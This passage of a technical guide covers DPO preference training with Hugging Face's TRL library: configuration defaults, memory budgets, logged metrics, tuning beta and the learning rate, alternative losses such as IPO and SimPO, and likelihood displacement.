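The `model` argument is either a model's name on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models, or the path to a local folder. The next three arguments pass in the settings and the two datasets. `LoraConfig` describes the adapter. Its `r` is the width of the two thin matrices, `lora_alpha` divided by `r` (here 2) scales their output, and `all-linear` attaches an adapter to every linear layer except the output layer. Without `peft_config`, the trainer would update all the model's weights. The script passes no reference model, so the trainer uses the policy's starting state as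 the reference.

`trainer.train()` runs the job, and the last line saves the result. After LoRA training, the saved folder holds only the adapter, so loading it also requires the original model. PEFT's `merge_and_unload` function merges the adapter into the original weights to make a single ordinary model.

A developer can use a loss that TRL does not offer by subclassing `DPOTrainer` and overriding its `compute_loss` method. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 1.13.0 calls this the simplest way to customise training, since the subclass inherits data preparation, logging and checkpointing.

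### The command line

TRL can also run DPO from a terminal, without a script. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the library's page on the Python Package Index, gives the basic form, to which any setting in `DPOConfig` can be added:

```
trl dpo --model_name_or_path Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B \
    --dataset_name trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized \
    --num_train_epochs 1 \
    --output_dir qwen-dpo
```

The first line specifies the model, and the second specifies a dataset on the Hub that already has the right columns. The others set the number of passes over the data and the output folder. This command trains all the weights, and the default learning rate is suitable for that. `trl dpo --help` lists the remaining options. A script is easier to manage when you need to convert the data or add your own checks to the run.

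### Checkpoints

By default, TRL saves a checkpoint every 500 updates. A run of 313 updates therefore leaves no intermediate checkpoints, although the best version of the model may have come before the end. Lowering `save_steps` to 50 or 100 solves this for an adapter. With full training, each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 84 gigabytes, because it includes the optimiser's statistics as well as the weights. Setting `save_only_model=True` cuts this to 28 gigabytes, but TRL then can't resume an interrupted run from where it stopped. Setting `save_total_limit` makes TRL delete older checkpoints automatically.

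### Defaults that cause trouble

| Setting | Default | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| `num_train_epochs` | 3 | Too many passes for much preference data |
| `learning_rate` | 1e-6 | Too low for a LoRA adapter |
| `beta` | 0.1 | Holds the policy only loosely to the reference model |
| `max_length` | 1,024 tokens | Cuts the ends off long answers |
| Number format, if the model is given by name | float32 | Doubles the memory for weights compared with bfloat16 |

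Three passes through the data is more than many DPO runs use. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, trained on each of their final preference datasets once. Stopping a three-pass run after the first pass differs from planning a one-pass run, because the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the planned length of the run. After the first of three passes, it is still at two-thirds of its starting value, whereas a one-pass run would have brought it down to zero.

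The default learning rate of 1e-6 is meant for training all the weights. It is a fiftieth of the default in the general trainer that TRL builds on. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters, but TRL does not raise the rate automatically for them, so a LoRA run with default settings can finish without an error and leave the model almost unchanged.

The limit of 1,024 tokens applies to the prompt and answer together, and the trainer cuts any excess from the end. With a 900-token prompt, only the first 124 tokens of each answer remain. If the two answers differ only after that point, they become identical and the policy learns nothing from the pair. Truncation also removes the end-of-answer token, so the policy gets no training on when to stop. An older option keeps the end of the sequence instead, but version 2.0 will remove it. It is safer to count the tokens in every prompt with its longer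 answer, set `max_length` above nearly all the totals, and drop the few pairs that exceed it. For models that also read images, Hugging Face advises turning truncation off with `max_length=None`, because truncation could remove part of an image and cause an error.

Two scripts that look equivalent can train at different precision, because the number format of the weights depends on how the script supplies the model. If the script passes a model name, DPOTrainer loads the weights in float32, which takes four bytes per weight. If the script first loads the model with the Transformers function `from_pretrained`, current versions use the format the model was published in, often bfloat16.

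For full training, storing the weights in float32 has a real advantage over bfloat16, which can round small updates away. In bfloat16, numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. With a learning rate of 1e-6, a typical update changes a weight by about 0.000001, so a weight of 0.01 rounds back to its old value every time, even over thousands of updates. In float32 the gap is less than a billionth, so the updates accumulate. TRL's `bf16` setting, which is on by default, does much of the arithmetic in bfloat16 for speed but doesn't change the precision of the stored weights.

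LoRA avoids the problem because it freezes the base model's weights. They can stay in bfloat16, while PEFT normally keeps the small adapter in float32. The script above therefore specifies bfloat16.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Full training in float32 takes 28 gigabytes for the weights and another 28 for their gradients. The AdamW optimiser keeps two running statistics per weight, which adds 56. A separate reference model in the same format has no gradients or optimiser statistics, so it adds only 28 gigabytes, a quarter of what the policy takes. The total is 140 gigabytes.

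The reference model's log-probabilities never change during an ordinary DPO run, so TRL can compute them once, before training. Setting `precompute_ref_log_probs=True` does this and stores only two numbers per pair. The reference model then doesn't have to stay in memory during training, which reduces the total to 112 gigabytes. Precomputing also saves time if the run makes several passes over the data, since the trainer would otherwise recompute the log-probabilities on each pass.

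When a pipeline needs a live reference model, loading it in 8-bit form is another way to save memory. A documentation page on Mintlify shows how to load an 8-bit copy and pass it to the trainer. The copy would take about 7 gigabytes instead of 28. But compression slightly changes the reference model's log-probabilities, so the policy and reference no longer agree exactly at the start of training.

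LoRA saves far more memory. On a model with the shape of Llama 2 7B, the adapter in the script above has about 40 million weights. Together with their gradients and optimiser statistics, these weights take 0.6 gigabytes.

| Set-up | Model weights (GB) | Other training state (GB) | Reference model (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, float32 reference | 28 | 84 | 28 | 140 |
| Full training, 8-bit reference | 28 | 84 | 7 | 119 |
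| Full training, precomputed log-probabilities | 28 | 84 | 0 | 112 |
| LoRA, float32 weights | 28 | 0.6 | 0 | 28.6 |
| LoRA, bfloat16 weights | 14 | 0.6 | 0 | 14.6 |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.1 |

The LoRA rows have no reference model because the original weights can serve as the reference when the adapter is switched off. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes how torchtune, another training library, does this. Torchtune turns the adapters off, computes the reference log-probabilities with the base model, and turns the adapters on again. One of a new adapter's two matrices contains only zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first, and the policy and reference start out the same.

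DPO should measure changes from the model after SFT. If the model already has an adapter from SFT, switching that adapter off would instead give the model before SFT. The simplest solution is to merge the SFT adapter into the weights first and then train a new one with DPO.

These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Activation memory grows with the length and number of sequences, and each pair counts as two sequences. By default, TRL reduces this memory with gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when needed. If memory still runs out, the developer can halve `per_device_train_batch_size` and double `gradient_accumulation_steps`, which keeps the number of pairs per update the same.

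An 80-gigabyte GPU therefore has plenty of room for LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, but full training in float32 needs several. Adding GPUs reduces the memory needed on each one only if the software divides the weights and training state among them. FSDP and DeepSpeed ZeRO do this, and both work with TRL. Dividing 140 gigabytes evenly over eight GPUs puts 17.5 gigabytes on each, before activations. Plain data parallelism instead puts a full copy on every GPU.

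### Quantised loading and Liger kernels

Quantised loading stores each frozen weight in 4 or 8 bits. Combining it with LoRA is known as QLoRA. The script passes a `quantization_config` to DPOTrainer together with the `peft_config`. TRL uses the quantisation settings only when the trainer loads the model by name, and ignores them if the script has already loaded the model.

4-bit quantisation shrinks some models less than expected. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters, which would take about 13 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The standard quantisation software compresses only ordinary linear layers, but this model stores most of its weights in another form. Those weights stayed in bfloat16, so the loaded model took 47.8 gibibytes (about 51 gigabytes) and did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU. Unsloth's own software compressed them too and trained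 the model in under 28 gibibytes. Unsloth was testing its own software and did not use DPO, but the memory problem would be the same. Checking memory use straight after loading the model will reveal it.

Setting `use_liger_kernel=True` turns on Liger kernels, GPU routines that reduce memory use during each training step. The model's scores for every vocabulary token at every position can take up a large part of a DPO step's memory. The default batch of 8 pairs contains 16 sequences. With 1,024 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 1.6 billion scores, which take 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and their gradients take the same again. Liger computes the scores in pieces, so they are never all in memory at once. Hugging Face says Liger generally cuts memory use by 60%, though the saving depends on the model and sequence length.

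TRL rejects some combinations of these options:

| Option | Cannot be combined with |
|---|---|
| Liger kernels | Precomputed reference log-probabilities, several losses at once, or custom evaluation metrics |
| Precomputed reference log-probabilities | Streaming datasets, which the software reads bit by bit |
| Updating the reference model during training (`sync_ref_model`) | Precomputed reference log-probabilities, or an adapter without a separate reference model |

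Anyone short of memory therefore has to choose between Liger and precomputing. For full training of a 7-billion-parameter model at the default batch size and length, precomputing is the better choice because it saves 28 gigabytes, while Liger saves at most about 7 on the scores. With LoRA, Liger is the better choice because there is no reference copy for precomputing to remove. Liger also saves more on longer sequences, since the memory for scores rises in proportion to sequence length.

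### The logged metrics

TRL prints a line of figures every ten updates. By default it sends them to no tracking service, so the `report_to` setting is needed for charts. These are the figures specific to preference training:

| Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | Average implicit reward of the chosen answers |
| `rewards/rejected` | Average implicit reward of the rejected answers |
| `rewards/margins` | Average of the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's |
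| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Average log-probability that the policy gives to the chosen or rejected answers |

The same names with `eval_` in front refer to the test pairs.

Dividing a reward by beta gives the change in log-probability. If beta is 0.1 and `rewards/chosen` is −0.5, the chosen answers' log-probabilities have fallen by 5 on average. This change is easier to interpret than `logps/chosen`, which depends heavily on which answers are in the batch. Rewards from runs with different betas are not directly comparable, because the same reward represents a smaller change at a higher beta.

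TRL also logs `grad_norm`, the size of the gradient before the trainer caps it at 1, and `entropy`, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls sharply, the policy is concentrating its probability on fewer tokens.

### The first steps of a healthy run

At the first update, both rewards and the margin should be zero and the loss should be 0.693, because the policy still matches the reference model. TRL turns off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it should not make the two models differ. An accuracy of zero is also normal, because a pair counts as correct only if the chosen answer's reward is higher, and here the two rewards are equal. Tiny rounding differences can instead push the accuracy to around 50%.

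The table shows what a healthy run might look like with a beta of 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, and the losses are calculated as if every pair had the average margin.

| Stage | `rewards/chosen` | `rewards/rejected` | `rewards/margins` | Loss | `rewards/accuracies` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.693 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Soon after | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.668 | Just above 0.5 |
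| Later | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.437 | Well above 0.5 |

The margin usually grows mainly because the rejected answers become less likely. The chosen answers often become less likely too, which is sometimes harmful.

Real losses are higher than those in the table because margins vary between pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 1.6 and the other half −0.4. The average is still 0.6, but the loss is 0.55 and the accuracy is only 50%. A rising margin with a flat accuracy can therefore mean that the policy is widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly.

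If the rewards are clearly different from zero at the start, the reference model is probably the wrong one, such as the version from before SFT, or a compressed one. If the loss is still about 0.69 after 100 updates, the learning rate is probably too low for the adapter, or truncation has made the chosen and rejected answers identical. Training on about 30 pairs for many passes quickly shows whether the set-up works. The policy should soon memorise the pairs, and the loss should fall towards zero. If this doesn't happen, the fault is in the code or settings, not the quality of the data.

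A loss that falls very fast is also a bad sign. If accuracy reaches nearly 100% within the first few dozen updates on both the training and the test pairs, some simple feature probably distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the training accuracy keeps rising while `eval_rewards/accuracies` stays flat, the policy is memorising individual pairs. In runs with several passes over the data, the training loss then often drops suddenly at the start of the second pass, when the pairs repeat.

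## Choosing beta, the learning rate and the loss function

Beta, the learning rate and the number of updates together determine how far DPO moves the policy from the reference model. They partly substitute for one another, so it makes sense to choose them together. The loss function matters less, although some alternatives fix specific faults in the standard loss.

### What beta controls

Let Δ be the gap between the two answers' log-ratios:

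$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The margin is βΔ, and σ(βΔ) is the policy's implied probability that a judge would pick the chosen answer. For this probability to reach 0.9, βΔ must equal log 9, or about 2.2. That requires a Δ of about 22 with a beta of 0.1, or about 4.4 with a beta of 0.5.

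| Implied probability | Gap at β = 0.01 | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 220 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 460 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 691 | 69 | 13.8 |

A gap of 22 is spread over many tokens, so the change per token is much smaller. If a 200-token rejected answer accounts for the whole gap, its tokens become about 10% less likely on average. A gap of 4.4 makes them about 2% less likely.

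### How the settings work together

The table shows the gap that would fit a given preference. Whether training reaches that gap depends on the size and number of the updates. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so beta both multiplies the whole gradient and determines how quickly a pair loses influence as its gap grows.

Because beta multiplies the gradient, lowering it can keep the policy closer to the reference model, which is the reverse of its usual effect. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. As expected, the KL divergence from the reference model was higher with a beta of 0.002 (0.83 per token) than with a beta of 0.01 (0.54). But with a beta of 0.0005, the gradients were so weak that the policy barely moved.

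Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that a pair stops affecting training once its gradient falls below some small value *g*. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to *g* gives the gap at that point:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{g} - 1\right).$$

If beta is below 2*g*, training never starts. The gap is largest when beta is about 4.6*g* and shrinks at higher values. In these experiments *g* was about 0.0006, so the peak is near a beta of 0.003.

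Most DPO runs use AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient by the same number therefore barely changes the updates, so the problem appears only at very small betas. Each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Over 313 updates, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1e-5 to zero, each weight can move by at most about 0.0016. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of updates doubles this limit.

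Under AdamW, beta has most of its effect later in the run, when the gaps are larger. At a gap Δ of 1, a pair's weight, σ(−βΔ), is 0.48 with a beta of 0.1 and 0.38 with a beta of 0.5. At a gap of 10, the weights are 0.27 and 0.007, so the pair has almost no influence at the higher beta. If a short run at a low learning rate never produces large gaps, changing beta will make little difference.

The Allen Institute's 2024 tests for Tülu 3 show how the settings substitute for one another. The tests used a version of the DPO loss that averages over tokens, which requires much larger betas. The model scored 55.7 before preference training.

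| Learning rate | Beta | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Training made the model worse with three passes over the data, a learning rate of 5e-7 and a beta of 5. Raising beta, lowering the learning rate and making fewer passes all helped, and making only one pass helped most.

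Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, found a similar pattern in more than 3,500 runs with 17 algorithms on 2-billion-parameter models. The best runs tended to use the smallest learning rates and relatively weak KL penalties. The researchers suggest that a developer can limit the size of updates or hold the policy close to the reference model, but that doing both may restrict the policy too much. DPO did best at a learning rate of 1e-7 on all three tasks, but that was the lowest rate they tried, so an even lower one might have done better. Their DPO was online, so the exact values may not carry over to offline training.

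### An order for tuning

The learning rate is the best setting to tune first, because a bad value can ruin a run at any beta. A first search can try learning rates about a factor of three apart, with beta fixed at 0.1 and one pass over the data.

| Setting | First value | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, all weights | 5e-7 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Learning rate, LoRA adapter | 1e-5 | 1e-6 to 3e-5 |
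| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Beta, standard loss | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 |

The range for full training covers the learning rates used in recent work. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched from 3e-7 to 1e-6 on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Hugging Face suggests the first value for adapters, but lower rates can also work. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used DPO to train a LoRA adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model at 1e-6, which raised the model's score on school mathematics from 75.8 to 83.9.

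The next choice is how long to train. If the model is still improving at the end of one pass, a second pass or more data may help. If an earlier checkpoint is better than the final one, the run should be shorter. The Olmo 3 developers looked for the best stopping point by varying the size of their dataset. With 5,000 pairs, one pass takes 313 updates at a batch size of 16 but only 40 at a batch size of 128, so a learning rate that suits one batch size may be wrong for the other.

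Beta is the last setting to tune. If the model has learned the preference but has also changed in unwanted ways, a higher beta may help. If the preference is still weak although the learning rate and run length seem right, a lower beta is worth trying. After a large change in beta, it makes sense to retest the learning rates on either side of the current one.

You can't choose the best beta by comparing DPO losses. A loss of 0.437 corresponds to a gap of 6 when beta is 0.1, but only 1.2 when beta is 0.5. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and another with a beta of 0.02 at half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 differed by about 14 percentage points.

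Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that makes runs easier to compare:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \log 2}{\beta}.$$

Subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing the result by beta gives a rescaled loss, which a developer can calculate from the figures TRL already logs. For a given beta, the same policy minimises both losses. A DPO loss of 0.437 becomes −2.6 at a beta of 0.1 and −0.5 at a beta of 0.5. The rescaled loss shows which policy has moved further on the preference pairs, but choosing between the policies still means comparing their answers.

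### Alternative losses in TRL

Practitioners are most likely to consider these alternatives. The starting betas for the standard, robust, APO and SimPO losses come from Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings from the original papers.

| Loss | Setting in TRL | Starting beta | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | `loss_type="sigmoid"` | 0.1 | |
| IPO | `loss_type="ipo"` | Depends on token averaging | Gaps that grow without limit |
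| Length-normalised DPO | `loss_type="sigmoid_norm"` | 5 | Long answers dominating the margin |
| Robust DPO | `loss_type="robust"` | 0.1 | Mislabelled pairs |
| APO-zero, APO-down | `loss_type="apo_zero"` or `"apo_down"` | 0.1 | No control over each answer's own probability |
| SimPO | `loss_type="simpo"` in `CPOConfig` | 2.5 | The need for a reference model |

The learning rates in the index are riskier to copy. They range from 2e-7 for APO to 1e-2 for IPO because the models in the papers are very different. The IPO rate comes from small synthetic problems and would ruin a language model, as it is 10,000 times `DPOTrainer`'s default.

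### IPO

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to avoid DPO's overfitting to pairs in which one answer is almost certain to be preferred. They describe preference training as maximising the average of a function Ψ(*p*) minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Here *p* is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to an alternative, and τ corresponds to beta.

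RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 2.2 at a probability of 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. The KL penalty is multiplied by a fixed number, so it can't offset an infinite value. This problem is common because most pairs appear once with one label, so the observed preference is 100%.

IPO uses Ψ(*p*) = *p* instead, which can never exceed 1. The loss on a pair becomes

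$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The target gap is 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1 and 1 when τ is 0.5. If the gap overshoots the target, the gradient reverses and reduces it. When judges disagree, the best gap is smaller. If a proportion *p* of the labels favour one answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of (2*p* − 1)/(2τ). With τ at 0.1 and 73% agreement, that gap is 2.3, whereas the standard DPO loss with a beta of 0.1 is lowest at a gap of 10.

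With the IPO loss in TRL, `beta` sets τ. The loss at the first update is 1/(4τ²), or 25 with the default `beta` of 0.1, so the usual check that the loss starts at 0.693 does not apply.

The right `beta` for `ipo` also depends on whether the installed version sums an answer's log-ratios over its tokens or averages them. Hugging Face documents averaging for `sigmoid_norm` but does not specify either method for `ipo`, so the trainer's code is the place to check. If the trainer averages them, a target of 5 per token means a total gap of about 1,000 for 200-token answers. Training would never get near that, so the target would not restrain the policy. A `beta` of 20 would bring the total target back to 5.

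### Length-normalised DPO

Standard DPO adds up the log-probability changes of all the tokens in an answer. If every token's log-probability changes by 0.02, a 100-token answer contributes 2 and a 500-token answer contributes 10. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written |*y*|, so both would contribute 0.02:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

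The averages are far smaller than the sums, so beta has to be larger. The Allen Institute used a beta of 5 for its final Tülu 3 models. For two answers of 250 tokens each, that is equivalent to a beta of 5/250, or 0.02, in the standard loss. A beta of 5 therefore constrains the policy less than the standard loss does with its usual 0.1, unless the answers are shorter than 50 tokens.

TRL does not adjust beta automatically when a developer selects `sigmoid_norm`. If beta stays at 0.1, an average gap of 0.1 per token lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.688, even though the total gap for 250-token answers is 25. Training would appear to have no effect while the policy moved steadily away from the reference model.

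In the Tülu 3 tests, the best length-normalised DPO run scored 57.3 and standard DPO scored 55.2. However, the developers tried six combinations of settings for the length-normalised loss and only one for the standard loss. Two of the six length-normalised runs scored below 55.2, so length-normalised DPO could have looked worse if the developers had tried only one combination for each loss. Ai2's training code still uses the length-normalised loss by default, according to its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* documentation.

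### Robust DPO

Robust DPO corrects for labels that are wrong at random. If ε is the proportion of pairs with swapped labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With an ε of 0.1, this loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss with the labels swapped. Averaging over random label errors cancels the swapped terms and leaves the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels.

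Robust DPO corrects for wrong labels on average but does not identify them, so a policy that can memorise individual pairs may still learn them. The loss also has no lower limit. With an ε of 0.1, once the margin is large, each further increase of 1 in the margin lowers the loss by about 0.125. Standard DPO's gradient approaches zero at that stage, so there is even more reason to avoid long runs with robust DPO.

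Conservative DPO is an alternative with a finite target. It is the ordinary DPO loss with smoothed labels, so it treats every label as correct with a probability of 1 − ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The conservative DPO loss is lowest where the policy's implied preference equals 1 − ε. When ε and beta are both 0.1, the target gap is 22. TRL's `label_smoothing` setting applies only to the robust DPO and EXO losses, so conservative DPO needs a custom loss function.

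For robust DPO, `label_smoothing` sets ε. Its default is 0, which makes the robust loss identical to standard DPO, so choosing `robust` alone has no effect. Hugging Face gives 0.1 as a typical value. A developer can get a better estimate by carefully relabelling a random sample of perhaps 200 pairs and using the fraction of original labels that were wrong.

### The two APO losses

Standard DPO controls only the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) also controls which way each answer's probability moves. With *r̂<sub>c</sub>* and *r̂<sub>r</sub>* for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the two versions are

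$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_c) - \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r).$$

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. Hugging Face recommends it when the chosen answers are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more, and suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

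APO-zero pushes up the chosen answer's probability most strongly when that answer's implicit reward is near zero. At a reward of −5, the push is less than 3% as strong, so APO-zero does little for a chosen answer whose probability has already collapsed. Adding an SFT term to the loss is another way to raise the probability of chosen answers.

### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probabilities directly:

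$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The setting γ is a target by which the chosen answer should lead. Dividing it by beta gives the lead in average log-probability per token. TRL provides SimPO through an experimental trainer, `CPOTrainer`, with the settings in `CPOConfig`:

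```python
from trl.experimental.cpo import CPOConfig

settings = CPOConfig(
    loss_type="simpo",
    cpo_alpha=0.0,
    beta=2.5,
    simpo_gamma=1.375,
    learning_rate=1e-6,
    num_train_epochs=1,
)
```

Here `cpo_alpha=0.0` turns off the SFT term that the trainer adds by default, and `simpo_gamma` sets γ. The target lead is 1.375/2.5, or 0.55 per token.

Without a reference model, the loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of the run have to limit the change. SimPO uses less memory than DPO in full fine-tuning, but not when DPO uses a LoRA adapter or precomputed reference log-probabilities.

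### Comparisons between losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of loss functions, tuning each method separately with at least six betas and four learning rates. They included IPO, SimPO and APO-zero, and their main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and general chat. After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO, and some did worse. Results depended most on whether a loss compared the two answers, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or treated each separately, as APO-zero does, but even this mattered mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

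Spangher and colleagues also gave each algorithm the same search budget. DPO and IPO were among the best performers, but the trained models' win rates were measured on only 200 prompts, using a judge that was right about 70% of the time.

Li covered more losses but did not tune them individually. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with standard DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K. The table shows some of the results, including those for a 7-billion-parameter model where available. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single loss.

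| Loss | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | not tested |
| IPO | 52.4 | 81.4 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9 | not tested |
| Standard DPO | 49.8 | 83.9 |
| APO | 48.1 | not tested |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, no variant beat standard DPO by a statistically significant amount, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by only about 1 point, but the data can't support such a precise figure. Standard DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and Li used a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass. For 12 of the 20 methods, a data-shuffling bug also made all five runs end at exactly the same training loss, so the repeats were not fully independent.

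The SimPO results are especially hard to interpret. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which sets a target lead of 5 in average log-probability per token, instead of the recommended 0.55. At that target, the chosen answer's tokens are on average about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain, because it led DPO by only 2 points on 1,319 questions, and part of that lead came from writing answers in the format the scoring program expected.

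Li's experiments did not really test robust DPO either, which is designed to handle wrong preference labels. The preference pairs came from mathematics problems with known solutions, so wrong labels should have been rare.

The choice of data has made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of loss. With the same loss, Ivison and colleagues' average scores varied by 9.5 points across 14 datasets, and Pan and colleagues gained up to 10.7 points on AlpacaEval by improving the chosen answers. These gains can't be compared directly with those from the loss comparisons, which used different models and tests. Still, for most projects it is sensible to keep the standard loss, tune the learning rate, and spend the remaining effort on the preference pairs. An alternative loss is worth trying when the data or the training log shows the specific problem it was designed to fix.

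## When the preferred answers become less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can improve while the chosen answer itself becomes less likely, a failure that researchers call likelihood displacement. With a beta of 0.1 and reference log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen answer and −42 for the rejected one, these two policies have the same loss:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer compared with the start |
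|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −37 | −54 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 20 times more likely |
| Policy B | −43 | −60 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 20 times less likely |

Real runs often look like policy B. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks a small model, GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs. After one pass through the data, the average log-probabilities were −247.2 for the chosen answers and −258.9 for the rejected ones. They fell to −280.5 and −334.5 after 100 passes, and to −308.3 and −436.9 after 1,000. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 even though the chosen answers became less likely. Few developers would train for 1,000 passes, but the same pattern appears in much shorter runs.

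### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, at least one other answer must become more likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with three answers, one of which never appears in the data. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers start at 0.4 each and the unseen answer at 0.2. Training could take the first two to 0.2 and 0.02, making the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, while the unseen answer rises to 0.78. The paper proposes adding a term to the loss that holds the pair's combined probability constant. The pair would then end at 0.73 and 0.07, still a ratio of ten to one, and the unseen answer would stay at 0.2.

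The harm depends on which unseen answers gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested the simplest case, in which a model replies to a statement with a single token to show whether it agrees. After SFT on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the lowest probability the preferred token reached, averaged over ten prompts.

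| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

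The largest fall, in the last row, was harmless because the probability went to "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space. The smallest fall, in the Gemma row, moved some probability to the opposite answer. The size of a fall therefore doesn't reliably show how harmful it is. Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO, whose loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers.

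### The refusal experiment

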